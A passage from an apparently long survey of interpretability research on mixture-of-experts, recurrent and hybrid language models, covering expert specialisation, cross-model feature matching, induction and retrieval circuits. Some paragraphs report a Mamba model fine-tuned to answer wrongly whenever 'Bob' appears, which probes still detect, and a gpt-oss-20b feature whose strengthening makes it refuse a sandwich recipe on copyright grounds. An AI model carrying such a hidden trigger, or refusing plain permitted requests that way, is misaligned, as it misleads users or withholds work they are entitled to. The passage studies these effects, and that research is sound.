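| Which neurons matter for each kind of text (Zhou and colleagues) | Distinct sets for each subject and format, spread over mixed experts | Distinctions finer than the chosen groups of text |
| Which expert drives each feature (Zhuo and colleagues) | Experts for narrow subjects and experts for text form, in the same layer | Whether removing an expert damages its specialism |

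Zhou and colleagues found mixed experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Zhuo and colleagues found an expert for Java in the same model. These results on neurons and features are fairly compatible. A broad subject such as code involves many experts, each of which can have a narrower role within it. Those experts can also do other work, as expert 72 does.

Researchers agree less about whether the expert is a useful unit for understanding a model. Wang and colleagues think experts are at least as hard to understand as hidden states, while Zhuo and colleagues gave a short label to every expert in a layer. But those labels summarise features from an SAE, so the researchers had to interpret the layer's activations first and could not have written the labels just from knowing which experts ran.

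### What to expect from closed MoE models

A closed MoE model probably has experts that specialise to some degree, because all six models that Zhou and colleagues examined do. It is much harder to predict how strongly they specialise, or whether they do so by subject, word or task. The extra share of picks ranges from 3.7 to 26 percentage points across those six models, which are all open and far smaller than the largest models. Google hasn't disclosed the details of Gemini's design that seem to matter most for specialisation.

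The number of experts is one of those details. With 128 experts in a layer, Qwen3 can send Java and web pages to different experts. In a layer with eight experts, like Mixtral's, each expert has to handle a much broader range of work. A closed model with many hundreds of experts might divide Java further, or several of its experts might do nearly the same thing.

Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, identified the experts that consistently contained important neurons as models answered questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the models with shared experts, which run on every token, the ten experts that appeared most often were all shared. In gpt-oss-20b, which has no shared experts, the work was spread more widely. The contrast is exaggerated, because running on every token gives shared experts more chances to appear. Even so, a study of a closed model's routed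 experts could miss much of what its layers do if the model also has shared ones.

The balancing method is equally hard to guess from outside. If two companies built identical layers but only one balanced over micro-batches, that company's model would probably have much weaker subject specialisation. Limits on which GPUs a token can reach, like those in DeepSeek-V3, would also affect the choice of experts.

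Training data may also affect how experts specialise. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 has so many experts for computing and maths because its developers trained it on a lot of both, but this is a conjecture because the developers haven't disclosed the mix of training data. A model also trained on images and sound might reserve some experts for these, which an analysis of text would not reveal.

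For these reasons, a map of Qwen3's experts is a poor guide to the experts in Gemini. The method of Zhuo and colleagues carries over better because it works on any layer that adds up weighted expert outputs, and a shared expert is just one more term in the sum. But the method requires the output of every active expert, so on a closed model only the company that runs it, or someone the company gives access to, could use it.

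## Do other architectures learn the same features and circuits as dense transformers?

Small recurrent models learn many of the same features as small transformers, as far as SAEs can detect. Mamba has a circuit that continues repeated text, as the induction circuit does in transformers, but it is made of different parts. The evidence on MoE models is weaker, because the main comparison uses a doubtful test for whether a feature is shared.

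### Two ways to compare features

Since separately trained models don't share coordinates, researchers compare when features are active, not which directions they have.

One way to compare two models' features is to train a separate SAE on each model, run both models on the same text, and record how active every feature is on every token. Researchers then match each feature in the first model to the feature in the second whose activity correlates with it most closely. If both models have a feature that responds only to days of the week, the correlation will be close to 1, whatever direction represents that feature in each model.

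The other way is to train one crosscoder on both models. Each of its features has a single activation fᵢ on a given token but two vectors, aᵢ for the first model and bᵢ for the second:

first model's activation ≈ Σ fᵢ aᵢ

second model's activation ≈ Σ fᵢ bᵢ

A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations should have two long vectors. If it helps reconstruct only the first model's activations, training should shrink bᵢ towards zero. This removes the need to match features afterwards, but the result depends on how training divides the features between the models.

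### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the dense transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a recurrent model with no attention layers. The models are a good pair to compare because they share a tokenizer, training data and residual stream width. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they measured its highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

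The average was 0.74, which is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

| What Pythia's features were matched with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a second Pythia | SAE and model seed | 0.76 |
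| SAEs on Mamba | SAE, model and architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Individual features vary more than these averages suggest, but over 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia. Wang and colleagues found slightly lower correlations with RWKV, another recurrent design. They found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba when they compared single neurons instead of SAE features.

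The gap of 0.02 probably understates the effect of architecture, because a larger pool of possible matches tends to produce a higher best correlation. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but 295,000 in the second Pythia.

Many of the closest matches are also unsurprising. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, but features with near-perfect matches mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a digit, which any language model has to represent. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Complexity also lowers the correlations between the two Pythia models, so comparing against them helps separate its effect from that of architecture.

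Matching features also tended to sit at the same relative depth. For example, features in layer 4 of the 12-layer Pythia model most often matched features around layer 8 of the 24-layer Mamba model.

### Why dictionary size matters

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) ran Pythia-70m and Mamba-130m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and report even closer agreement between the two models' middle layers. They measured the overlap between two features as the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was, ignoring how strongly each was active. They concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature.

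"Align" here means an overlap above 0.35, a threshold the researchers chose after seeing the scores, and no feature scored above 0.412. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, an overlap of 0.412 means that only about 583 tokens activate both. Even features for single tokens evidently scored no higher, which is odd given the near-perfect matches in the earlier comparison.

Chance could produce such scores if the features are active often enough. If two unrelated features are each active on half of all tokens, their expected overlap is one third. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs of features, so their figure of 99.98% is little evidence that the two models share features.

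Their evidence of differences is even more limited, because it comes from the three Mamba features that fell below the threshold. One of these responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, hyphens and some capital letters. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time in a table. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated patterns.

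A simpler explanation is that the SAEs differed in size. Pythia's had 64 features for each dimension of the residual stream, or 32,768 total, while Mamba's had 16 per dimension, or 12,288. A smaller dictionary has to describe the same text with fewer features, so the SAE could have combined these patterns even if Mamba represents them separately. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that the kind of mixing suggests the architecture is the cause, but one pair of features isn't enough to show that. Retraining both SAEs at the same size would be a better test.

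Using SAE dictionaries of equal size can also widen the relative gap between architectures. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) counts the features that respond selectively to particular market conditions in a Mamba model and a transformer. An earlier version reported 283 for Mamba and 170 for the transformer, but the paper withdraws those figures because the two SAEs had different dimensions. With equal dictionaries, Mamba has 115 such features and the transformer has 20.

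### One dictionary for a dense and an MoE model

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer MoE model on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. The models used equal numbers of parameters per token. The researchers then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer and sorted its features by the lengths of their two vectors:

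Δ = ½ × [ (‖d‖ − ‖m‖) / max(‖d‖, ‖m‖) + 1 ]

where d is the feature's vector in the dense model and m its vector in the MoE model. Δ is 1 if only the dense model uses the feature, 0 if only the MoE model does, and 0.5 if the vectors are equally long. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features (Δ between 0.3 and 0.7), 3,226 dense-only features and 910 MoE-only features. On this count, the models share 82% of the features, and the dense model has more than three times as many of its own.

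The cutoffs are loose enough that a feature can count as MoE-only even when its dense vector is 60% as long as its MoE vector (Δ = 0.3).

Δ also doesn't measure whether a feature's vectors point in the same direction in the two models. Many of the "shared" features had nearly perpendicular vectors, and some had exactly opposite ones. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard crosscoder overstates how much the models share. Training the crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces two errors but counts only once towards the limit on active features.

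Perpendicular vectors are weak evidence of this, though. The two models learned their coordinates separately, so their directions for a concept would usually be unrelated even if both models represent it.

The opposite vectors may be a side effect of the attempted fix. Chaudhari and colleagues made some features use the same vector in both models, hoping these would capture what the models had in common. Earlier researchers had done this to compare a model with its fine-tuned copy, which keeps nearly the same coordinates. If instead the dense model represents a concept as (1, 0) and the MoE model represents it as (0, 1), the best single vector for both is (½, ½), which leaves errors of (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Because these errors are exactly opposite, the crosscoder can correct them with one more feature, but it would then count two shared features for a single concept.

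Nobody has tested this explanation. But a count based only on vector lengths can't measure how many concepts the models share, so the 18,940 shared features don't show that most of a dense model's features carry over to an MoE model.

The difference between 3,226 and 910 is also hard to interpret, because it comes from one pair of small models and the researchers did not examine what the features respond to. They describe the MoE model's features as more specialised, but a feature that is active on more text is usually less specialised, and the features exclusive to the MoE model were active more often than the shared ones. The features exclusive to the dense model were active less often than the shared ones.

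### Searching for features that only one model has

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, designed a crosscoder specifically to find differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its 131,072 features into three groups before training:

- 6,554 features (5%) can rebuild only the first model's activations.
- 6,554 features (5%) can rebuild only the second model's.
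- 117,964 features (90%) can rebuild both, with a separate vector for each model.

Training doesn't reward a feature in one of the small groups for helping with the other model, so it no longer pushes that feature to become shared. The shared features keep a separate vector for each model, so the two models aren't forced into the same coordinates.

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning. These models split text differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The researchers grouped tokens until the text matched, then compared the activations at the last token of each group. This aligned 99% of their test texts.

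They also checked that the shared features correspond in the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared features closest to it, and combined those features' Qwen vectors into a new direction. Adding this direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

#### What the crosscoder found

A feature in Qwen's group controls how far its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they suppressed it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. A feature in Llama's group made that model assert American superiority.

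Researchers found a feature in gpt-oss-20b for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was asked to recite. The researchers had not expected this feature, so the method can reveal differences that nobody was looking for.

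These findings provide little evidence about the effect of architecture. Llama and Qwen are both dense transformers. The second comparison pairs an MoE model with a dense one, but OpenAI could presumably have trained a dense model to refuse copyright requests too.

#### False positives

The crosscoder assigns 6,554 exclusive features to each model regardless of how many real differences there are, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are. In a test on artificial data with 102 known exclusive concepts, it recovered more of them than a standard crosscoder did but generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly placed in an exclusive group, and others matched no concept. In the real models, most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the false positives because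 a safety audit can discard them later but can't investigate a difference it never found.

To check a feature, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used the map to translate the feature's vector, and had Claude judge whether the original and translated vectors steered their models the same way. A feature got the highest exclusivity score if the two models' steered behaviours had nothing in common. All the political features got this score, but so did a Llama feature for floating islands. Qwen presumably also represents floating islands, so the map may have translated that feature badly.

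Even when only one model has a feature, other models may still represent the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may encode the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that makes it generate arguments for them.

### What SAEs leave out

Researchers knew all the concepts in the artificial data in advance, but in a real model they see only the features that the SAE or crosscoder finds. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen explained 82% of the variance in their activations, and the one for the small dense and MoE models explained 87%. The architectures might differ mainly in the unexplained part. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility for rare features, and add that a feature in the dictionary may be a combination of several that the model uses.

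The features an SAE finds depend partly on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, were less consistent across seeds than SAEs trained with the older penalty on total feature strength. Wang and colleagues used the older penalty, which may help explain their fairly high correlation of 0.81 between seeds. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, which used a variant of TopK, found the feature for Party positions with all three seeds they tried, but the one for American superiority with only two.

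Inconsistent features may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording or formatting. They also tend to lie in the same small subspaces of activation space each time, so two SAEs may be using different axes for the same plane. If one SAE's axes are turned 45 degrees from the other's, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its nearest match, even though both SAEs describe the plane completely.

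An unmatched feature in Mamba therefore doesn't show that Pythia lacks the information. Researchers could get a clearer result by retraining the SAEs on each model several times and comparing only the features that keep reappearing.

### The induction circuit, one token later

Circuits can be tested separately because researchers can find them by intervening on the model, without training an SAE. Wang and colleagues looked for the induction circuit in Mamba-130M using path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen routes.

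A Mamba layer moves information between tokens in two ways. A short convolution first mixes each token with the three before it, and the recurrent state then carries the result forward. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada" again, with each word as one token. The researchers worked backwards from the model's prediction of "Lovelace":

1. They took a run with another word in place of "Lovelace" and copied its recurrent state, just before the second "Ada", into the original run, one layer at a time. Patching layer 17 lowered the score of "Lovelace" by 8 to 10 points. No other layer lowered it by more than about 2.
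2. They then patched what went into layer 17's state at each position. Only the input at "wrote", the token after "Lovelace", had a large effect.
3. Finally, they changed what the convolution received at "wrote". Its output there depended on both "Ada" and "Lovelace".

Mamba stores the pair "Ada Lovelace" in its state one token after "Lovelace", then retrieves "Lovelace" from that state at the second "Ada". A transformer's induction circuit records the pair at "Lovelace" itself. The two circuits have the same function, but Mamba needs only one layer. Wang and colleagues found the same one-token delay in an early look at how Mamba handles the IOI task, and they don't know why it occurs.

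#### Is the delay typical of recurrent models?

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several designs on associative recall. In this task, a model reads key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then sees the key "C" again and has to answer with its value, "3".

The researchers replaced the key with another token, so the model no longer answered correctly, and then restored the original activation at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring it at the value, "3", recovers the correct answer, the first layer must have moved information about "C" to that position, as in the induction circuit. If restoring it at the final "C" recovers the correct answer, the first layer has already retrieved it. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models. The Based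 architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Design | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based has no ordinary attention, but its results resemble a transformer's. Mamba and DeltaNet finish the task within the first layer. Arora and colleagues found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, that layer's convolution moved information about the key to the token after the value. The same delay appears in Mamba-130M, which was trained on ordinary text, so it is probably typical of the Mamba architecture.

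The convolution makes the difference, since Mamba could not learn the task at all without it. On a harder task, in which the key and its value need not be next to each other, Mamba reached 93.4% even without the convolution, mainly by using a two-layer circuit like a transformer's. Knowing that a model is recurrent therefore isn't enough to predict which circuit it will have, because that also depends on the task and on one small component.

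### Do tools built for transformers work on recurrent models?

Several other architectures learn the same features and circuits as dense transformers, mainly because recurrent models also have a residual stream. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability tools on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

The first was steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs and is meant to make a behaviour more likely. Researchers compute the vector by averaging the residual stream over answers that show the behaviour, then subtracting the average over answers that don't. In Mamba 2.8B, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data. It had little or no effect on refusal and sycophancy in either model. Steering Mamba's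 recurrent state directly also worked, but combining it with ordinary steering added only slightly to the effect, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

The second tool, the tuned lens, learns a simple transformation for each layer that turns the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer in Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers.

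The third test is the closest to the deception alarm described at the start. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes only on the Alice prompts, but the probes could still identify the right answer on Bob prompts, where the model answered wrongly. Probes on BTLM did the same. The probing method therefore carried over to the recurrent design unchanged.

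#### Locating and editing facts

It is harder to find out which component does what. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. They ran each model on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", swapped in another athlete, and patched activations from the first run into the second to see which ones restored the answer "basketball". In both models, the activations that mattered were at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers.

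In Pythia, the feed-forward layers affected recall at the name but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that they retrieve the fact. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, and none of its components specialised in this way. Its output matrix, which writes each layer's result to the residual stream, had the largest effect at both the name and the end of the prompt.

The researchers could still edit facts in Mamba with ROME, which makes a small change to one matrix so that the model gives a new answer. ROME changes a feed-forward matrix in transformers, but in Mamba it worked on any of three matrices across a range of early and middle layers. The exception was that early-layer edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution carried over poorly to rephrased questions. A successful edit in Mamba therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the matrix that was changed. Methods that block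 attention between two tokens were harder to adapt because Mamba has no separate connection between tokens to cut.

### A new tool for the recurrent state

An ordinary SAE describes vectors, but in a layer such as Gated DeltaNet, each token updates the state with a matrix, the product of one key and one value. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built an SAE whose features have the same form. When keys and values have 128 numbers each, a feature takes 256 numbers, while an unrestricted matrix would take 16,384. Because features and updates have the same shape, researchers can replace an update with a feature and check whether the model's predictions change.

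Young worked mainly with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model. At 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested, inserting the feature changed the final predictions less than deleting the update did. But doing better than deletion is a weak test. In one of the three layers, the typical change was 0.40 with the feature and 1.09 with the update deleted. In another, it was 2.07 with the feature and 2.82 with the update deleted, so the feature prevented only about a quarter of the change that deletion caused.

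The special form of WriteSAE's features was not essential in this model. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and kept only the part of each feature that could be written as one key times one value. These features did equally well, beating deletion at 91.4% of positions in one layer, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. The special form helped more in Mamba-2, where WriteSAE's rate was 82.9%, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary SAE. In both cases, researchers needed a way to intervene on the state, which an SAE on the residual stream does not provide.

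The tool also allowed a new kind of steering. Young derived a formula that predicts how a change to the state will affect a later token's score, and used it to choose a direction to write into the state. When Young wrote that direction at three consecutive positions, words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third.

WriteSAE has not carried over well to other models. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, features beat deletion only 48% of the time in the layer tested, even though the SAE rebuilt the state more accurately than it had in the small model. In RWKV-7, the rate was 45%. In Mamba-2, the steering method had no effect and the formula did not predict how scores would change. When Young retrained WriteSAE on Qwen3.5-0.8B with other seeds, fewer than 1% of its features reappeared.

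## Which layers retrieve information in hybrid models?

In the hybrid models researchers have tested, attention layers do most of the retrieval, while recurrent layers largely determine what is retrieved. Early studies attributed retrieval almost entirely to attention because they switched off only the attention layers.

Retrieval here means finding a particular item earlier in the prompt, such as a name or number, and using it in the answer. Dense transformers do this with attention heads, which they have in every layer, but most hybrids have far fewer of these heads.

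| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 26 | 12 | about 2:1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 | 3:1 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 24 | 4 | 6:1 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 28 | 4 | 7:1 |
| Granite 4.0-H 7B | 36 | 4 | 9:1 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 44 | 44 | both in every layer |

Falcon-H1 is a parallel hybrid, which runs attention and recurrence side by side in each layer and adds their outputs. The others are sequential hybrids, which alternate between the two. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) cites a comparison of 72 small models in which one attention layer for every three to six recurrent layers was enough to match a transformer's recall. Jamba and Granite have a smaller proportion of attention layers than that.

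### The first answer: attention alone

Bick and colleagues described two kinds of head that together perform retrieval. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects the content of each option, such as "B. Access Point", into that option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these tokens and puts most of its weight on the one for the correct option.

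The first test used the dense Llama 3.1 8B, stripped of the layers and heads it did not need for MMLU, a general knowledge test. The stripped-down model scored 66%. Removing either its one remaining gather head or its one remaining aggregate head cut that to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Removing the same heads from the complete model had less effect. On a task with a 20-entry dictionary, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads could evidently perform part of the same function.

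Bick and colleagues then tested Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with six recurrent layers for each attention layer. When they stopped nine attention heads from collecting information at the final token, the MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on tests that depend more on knowledge and common sense stayed at 70%. They concluded that the attention layers perform the aggregating step in hybrids.

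In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park among essays, in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco. When they switched off attention while the models were writing their answers, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba all scored zero. Giving the models the text and question twice, which can help recurrent models, made no difference.

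Jamba needed only about 15% of its attention heads to find the sentence almost every time. The method chose the most sharply focused heads while the model was running, so the 15% was not a fixed set.

A narrower intervention gives better evidence. In RecurrentGemma-2B, Michalak and Abreu hid only the target sentence from attention while the model answered and left the other attention weights alone. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7%.

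Michalak and Abreu concluded that retrieval in hybrid models "depends exclusively on self-attention layers". They showed that these models need attention to retrieve, but they never removed a recurrent layer, so they didn't test whether retrieval needs those layers too. Switching off attention would reduce the score to zero even if retrieval needed both kinds of layer.

Borobia and colleagues removed the recurrent layers and the attention layers separately from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its MMLU score fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without its 18 recurrent layers and to 21.4% without its six attention layers. But removing the same number of layers at random did about as much damage on average across five benchmarks. A badly broken model scores near chance whichever layers are missing, so these scores are weak evidence of what each kind of layer does.

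Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, is more informative. It rose from 7.6 to 625 without attention and to 268,337 without the recurrent layers. But a single layer can distort the comparison. Five trials that each removed six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154. The four that kept the first layer averaged only 350, while the one that removed it reached 204,370.

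### Finding the value of mango

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) used more selective experiments to look for what the recurrent layers contribute. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight entries, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked, "What is the value of mango?" They wrote the start of the answer themselves, so the model only had to supply the next token, "wood".

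Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three recurrent layers, each followed by an attention layer. Counting layers from zero, Zeng and colleagues' account of this prompt is:

1. The first recurrent block, in layers 0 to 2, passes on which word is at each position.
2. The recurrent block in layers 16 to 18 has information about "mango" in its state. At the final position, it adds this information to the residual stream.
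3. The attention layer that follows, layer 19, uses it to form a query that matches the entry "mango=wood".
4. Layer 19 copies information about "wood" to the final position. Attention layers 23 and 27 perform the same lookup again.

Zeng and colleagues call layers 16 to 18 the address block and layer 19 the reader. They found the reader by cutting the network off after each layer in turn. The shortened model could not pick out the right value until it included layer 19. Its accuracy then jumped to two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's accuracy. Its scores on knowledge tests rose gradually as more layers were included.

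#### Removing blocks

Setting the output of the first block's recurrent layers to zero, while leaving its feed-forward layers in place, cut accuracy from 100% to 1%. Doing this to layer 0 alone cut it to 5%.

Removing the address block cut the share of the reader's attention on the mango entry from 0.83 to 0.06. It also cut the right value's lead over an alternative from 23.8 points to 11.6. Accuracy stayed at 100%, so checking only the answers would have missed these effects.

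#### Transplanting blocks

Zeng and colleagues then ran pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. For example, they could take the address block's output at the final position from a prompt about cherry and paste it into the prompt about mango. If that output determines what the reader looks up, the model should now answer "steel", even though the question is still about mango.

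Transplanting the whole address block worked in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on how the prompt laid out the dictionary. Transplanting any other recurrent block had no effect. Transplanting a single layer of the address block also had no effect, so testing one layer at a time would have missed the mechanism.

The address block affects the reader's attention mainly through the reader's query, and less through the keys of the dictionary entries. In a normal run, the requested entry receives about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. When the researchers recalculated attention using the query from a run without the address block and the keys from a normal run, this ratio fell to about 4. With the normal query and the keys from the run without the address block, it fell to about 120.

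The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Copying that state from the other prompt just before the final token redirected the answer 99% of the time, even though the model then processed the final token itself. This is strong evidence against the idea that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

### Swapping blocks between model families

Granite 4.0-H uses Mamba-2 for its recurrent layers, while Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. IBM and the Qwen Team trained them separately, so the two families do not share coordinates. To move blocks between them, Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps using ridge regression, which finds the matrix W that minimises

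Σ ‖W aₜ − bₜ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here aₜ and bₜ are matching activations in the two models, and the second term discourages large weights. The maps translated one model's activations into inputs for the borrowed block, then translated the block's output back. The models' own weights stayed the same.

The table shows the receiving model's percentage accuracy with no address block, with a linear map instead of the block, with the borrowed block's recurrent layers switched off, and with the complete borrowed block.

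| Block from | Receiving model | No block | Linear map | Recurrence off | Borrowed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
| Granite 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

In the first three rows, the borrowed block restores most of the accuracy and the controls do not. The fitted maps alone therefore cannot explain the result, and much of the restored accuracy must come from the borrowed recurrent computation. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching answers would be, because one model's component can replace the other's.

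The result in the last row is weaker. Granite 7B has two address blocks with an attention layer between them, and the researchers inserted the two blocks into Qwen without that layer. They also cut Qwen off after layer 19 to stop later attention layers from compensating, which limited its accuracy to 75% even with its own block. With Granite's blocks, accuracy was 46%, which is above the 35% with no block but well short of a successful replacement.

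### More blocks in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models, which all have three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The figures are averages over three dictionary layouts.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them (%) | Answers redirected by transplanting them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41 | 100 |
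| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34 | 75 |

In the four smaller models, one address block guides three readers, partly because the first reader's result influences the later two. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer. Researchers who found the mechanism in the 9B model and looked for one matching block in the 27B model would wrongly conclude that the larger model lacks the mechanism.

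Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is also the only MoE model of the six, and it performs much worse than the dense 27B model when its address blocks are missing. One model of each kind is too few to tell whether the experts cause the difference.

### Why removal and transplantation disagree

The two tests give opposite results for the two important blocks in Qwen3.5-9B:

| Block | Accuracy after removal (%) | Answers redirected by transplant (%) |
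|---|---|---|
| First block (layers 0 to 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Address block (layers 16 to 18) | 100 | 99 |

The model can find the right value without the address block because recurrent blocks after layer 19 also carry a weak signal about which entry the question asks for. When the address block is present, all the readers follow its stronger signal, so transplanting the block changes the answer. When it is removed, the weak signal is enough for layers 23 and 27 to find the right value. Removal therefore tests whether the model can manage without the block, but not whether the model normally uses it.

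The first block's transplant failed for another reason. The prompts differed only in the question, and the transplant changed only the final position, so it could not show what the block does for words in the dictionary. Zeng and colleagues tested those words separately by changing a value in the dictionary, then restoring the first block's original output at that word. The model gave the original value 98% of the time.

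Restoring the word's original input vector worked every time, so the first block passes on information that was already there. Replacing the block with a linear map didn't reduce retrieval accuracy, although it raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7. The fall to 1% therefore shows that later layers depend on the first block's output, but it doesn't show that the block itself retrieves information.

Removing a component also puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use. Setting the first block's recurrent output to zero raised perplexity to 1,059, so the model became bad at predicting text in general. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge a similar problem with their own ablations, which distort all later activations.

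Transplants are less disruptive because they use activations that the model actually produced. They can still create combinations that would not normally occur, such as a question about mango with an address for cherry. A successful transplant shows that a component can control the answer, but other components may also be able to.

### Following a name through two lookups

In the mango task, the question names the key, but *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions in which the model has to work out the key first. For example, given "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", answering "Where is the ball?" takes one lookup to find the key, Alice, and another to find the garden.

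They copied the residual stream at the final token from one story, the donor, into another, the recipient. In the donor, Alice has the ball and is in the office, a fact given on line 14. The recipient asks about a pen and puts the same people in different places. The place the model now favours reveals what the copied state contained:

| What the copied state contains | Place it should favour in the recipient |
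|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden, where the recipient puts Alice |
| A pointer to line 14 | Kitchen, where the recipient's line 14 puts Bob |
| None of these | Hall, where the recipient puts Carol, gains no advantage |

The hall is a baseline, in case the transplant raises the scores of all places at once. If Δ is the change in a place's score, then

key effect = Δ(garden) − Δ(hall)

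answer effect = Δ(office) − Δ(hall)

Kale and colleagues measured both effects at every layer of twelve models: five sequential hybrids, two parallel hybrids and five dense transformers. Each story had 17 facts. In these measurements, the facts linked arbitrary codes or first names to numbers, instead of linking people to rooms.

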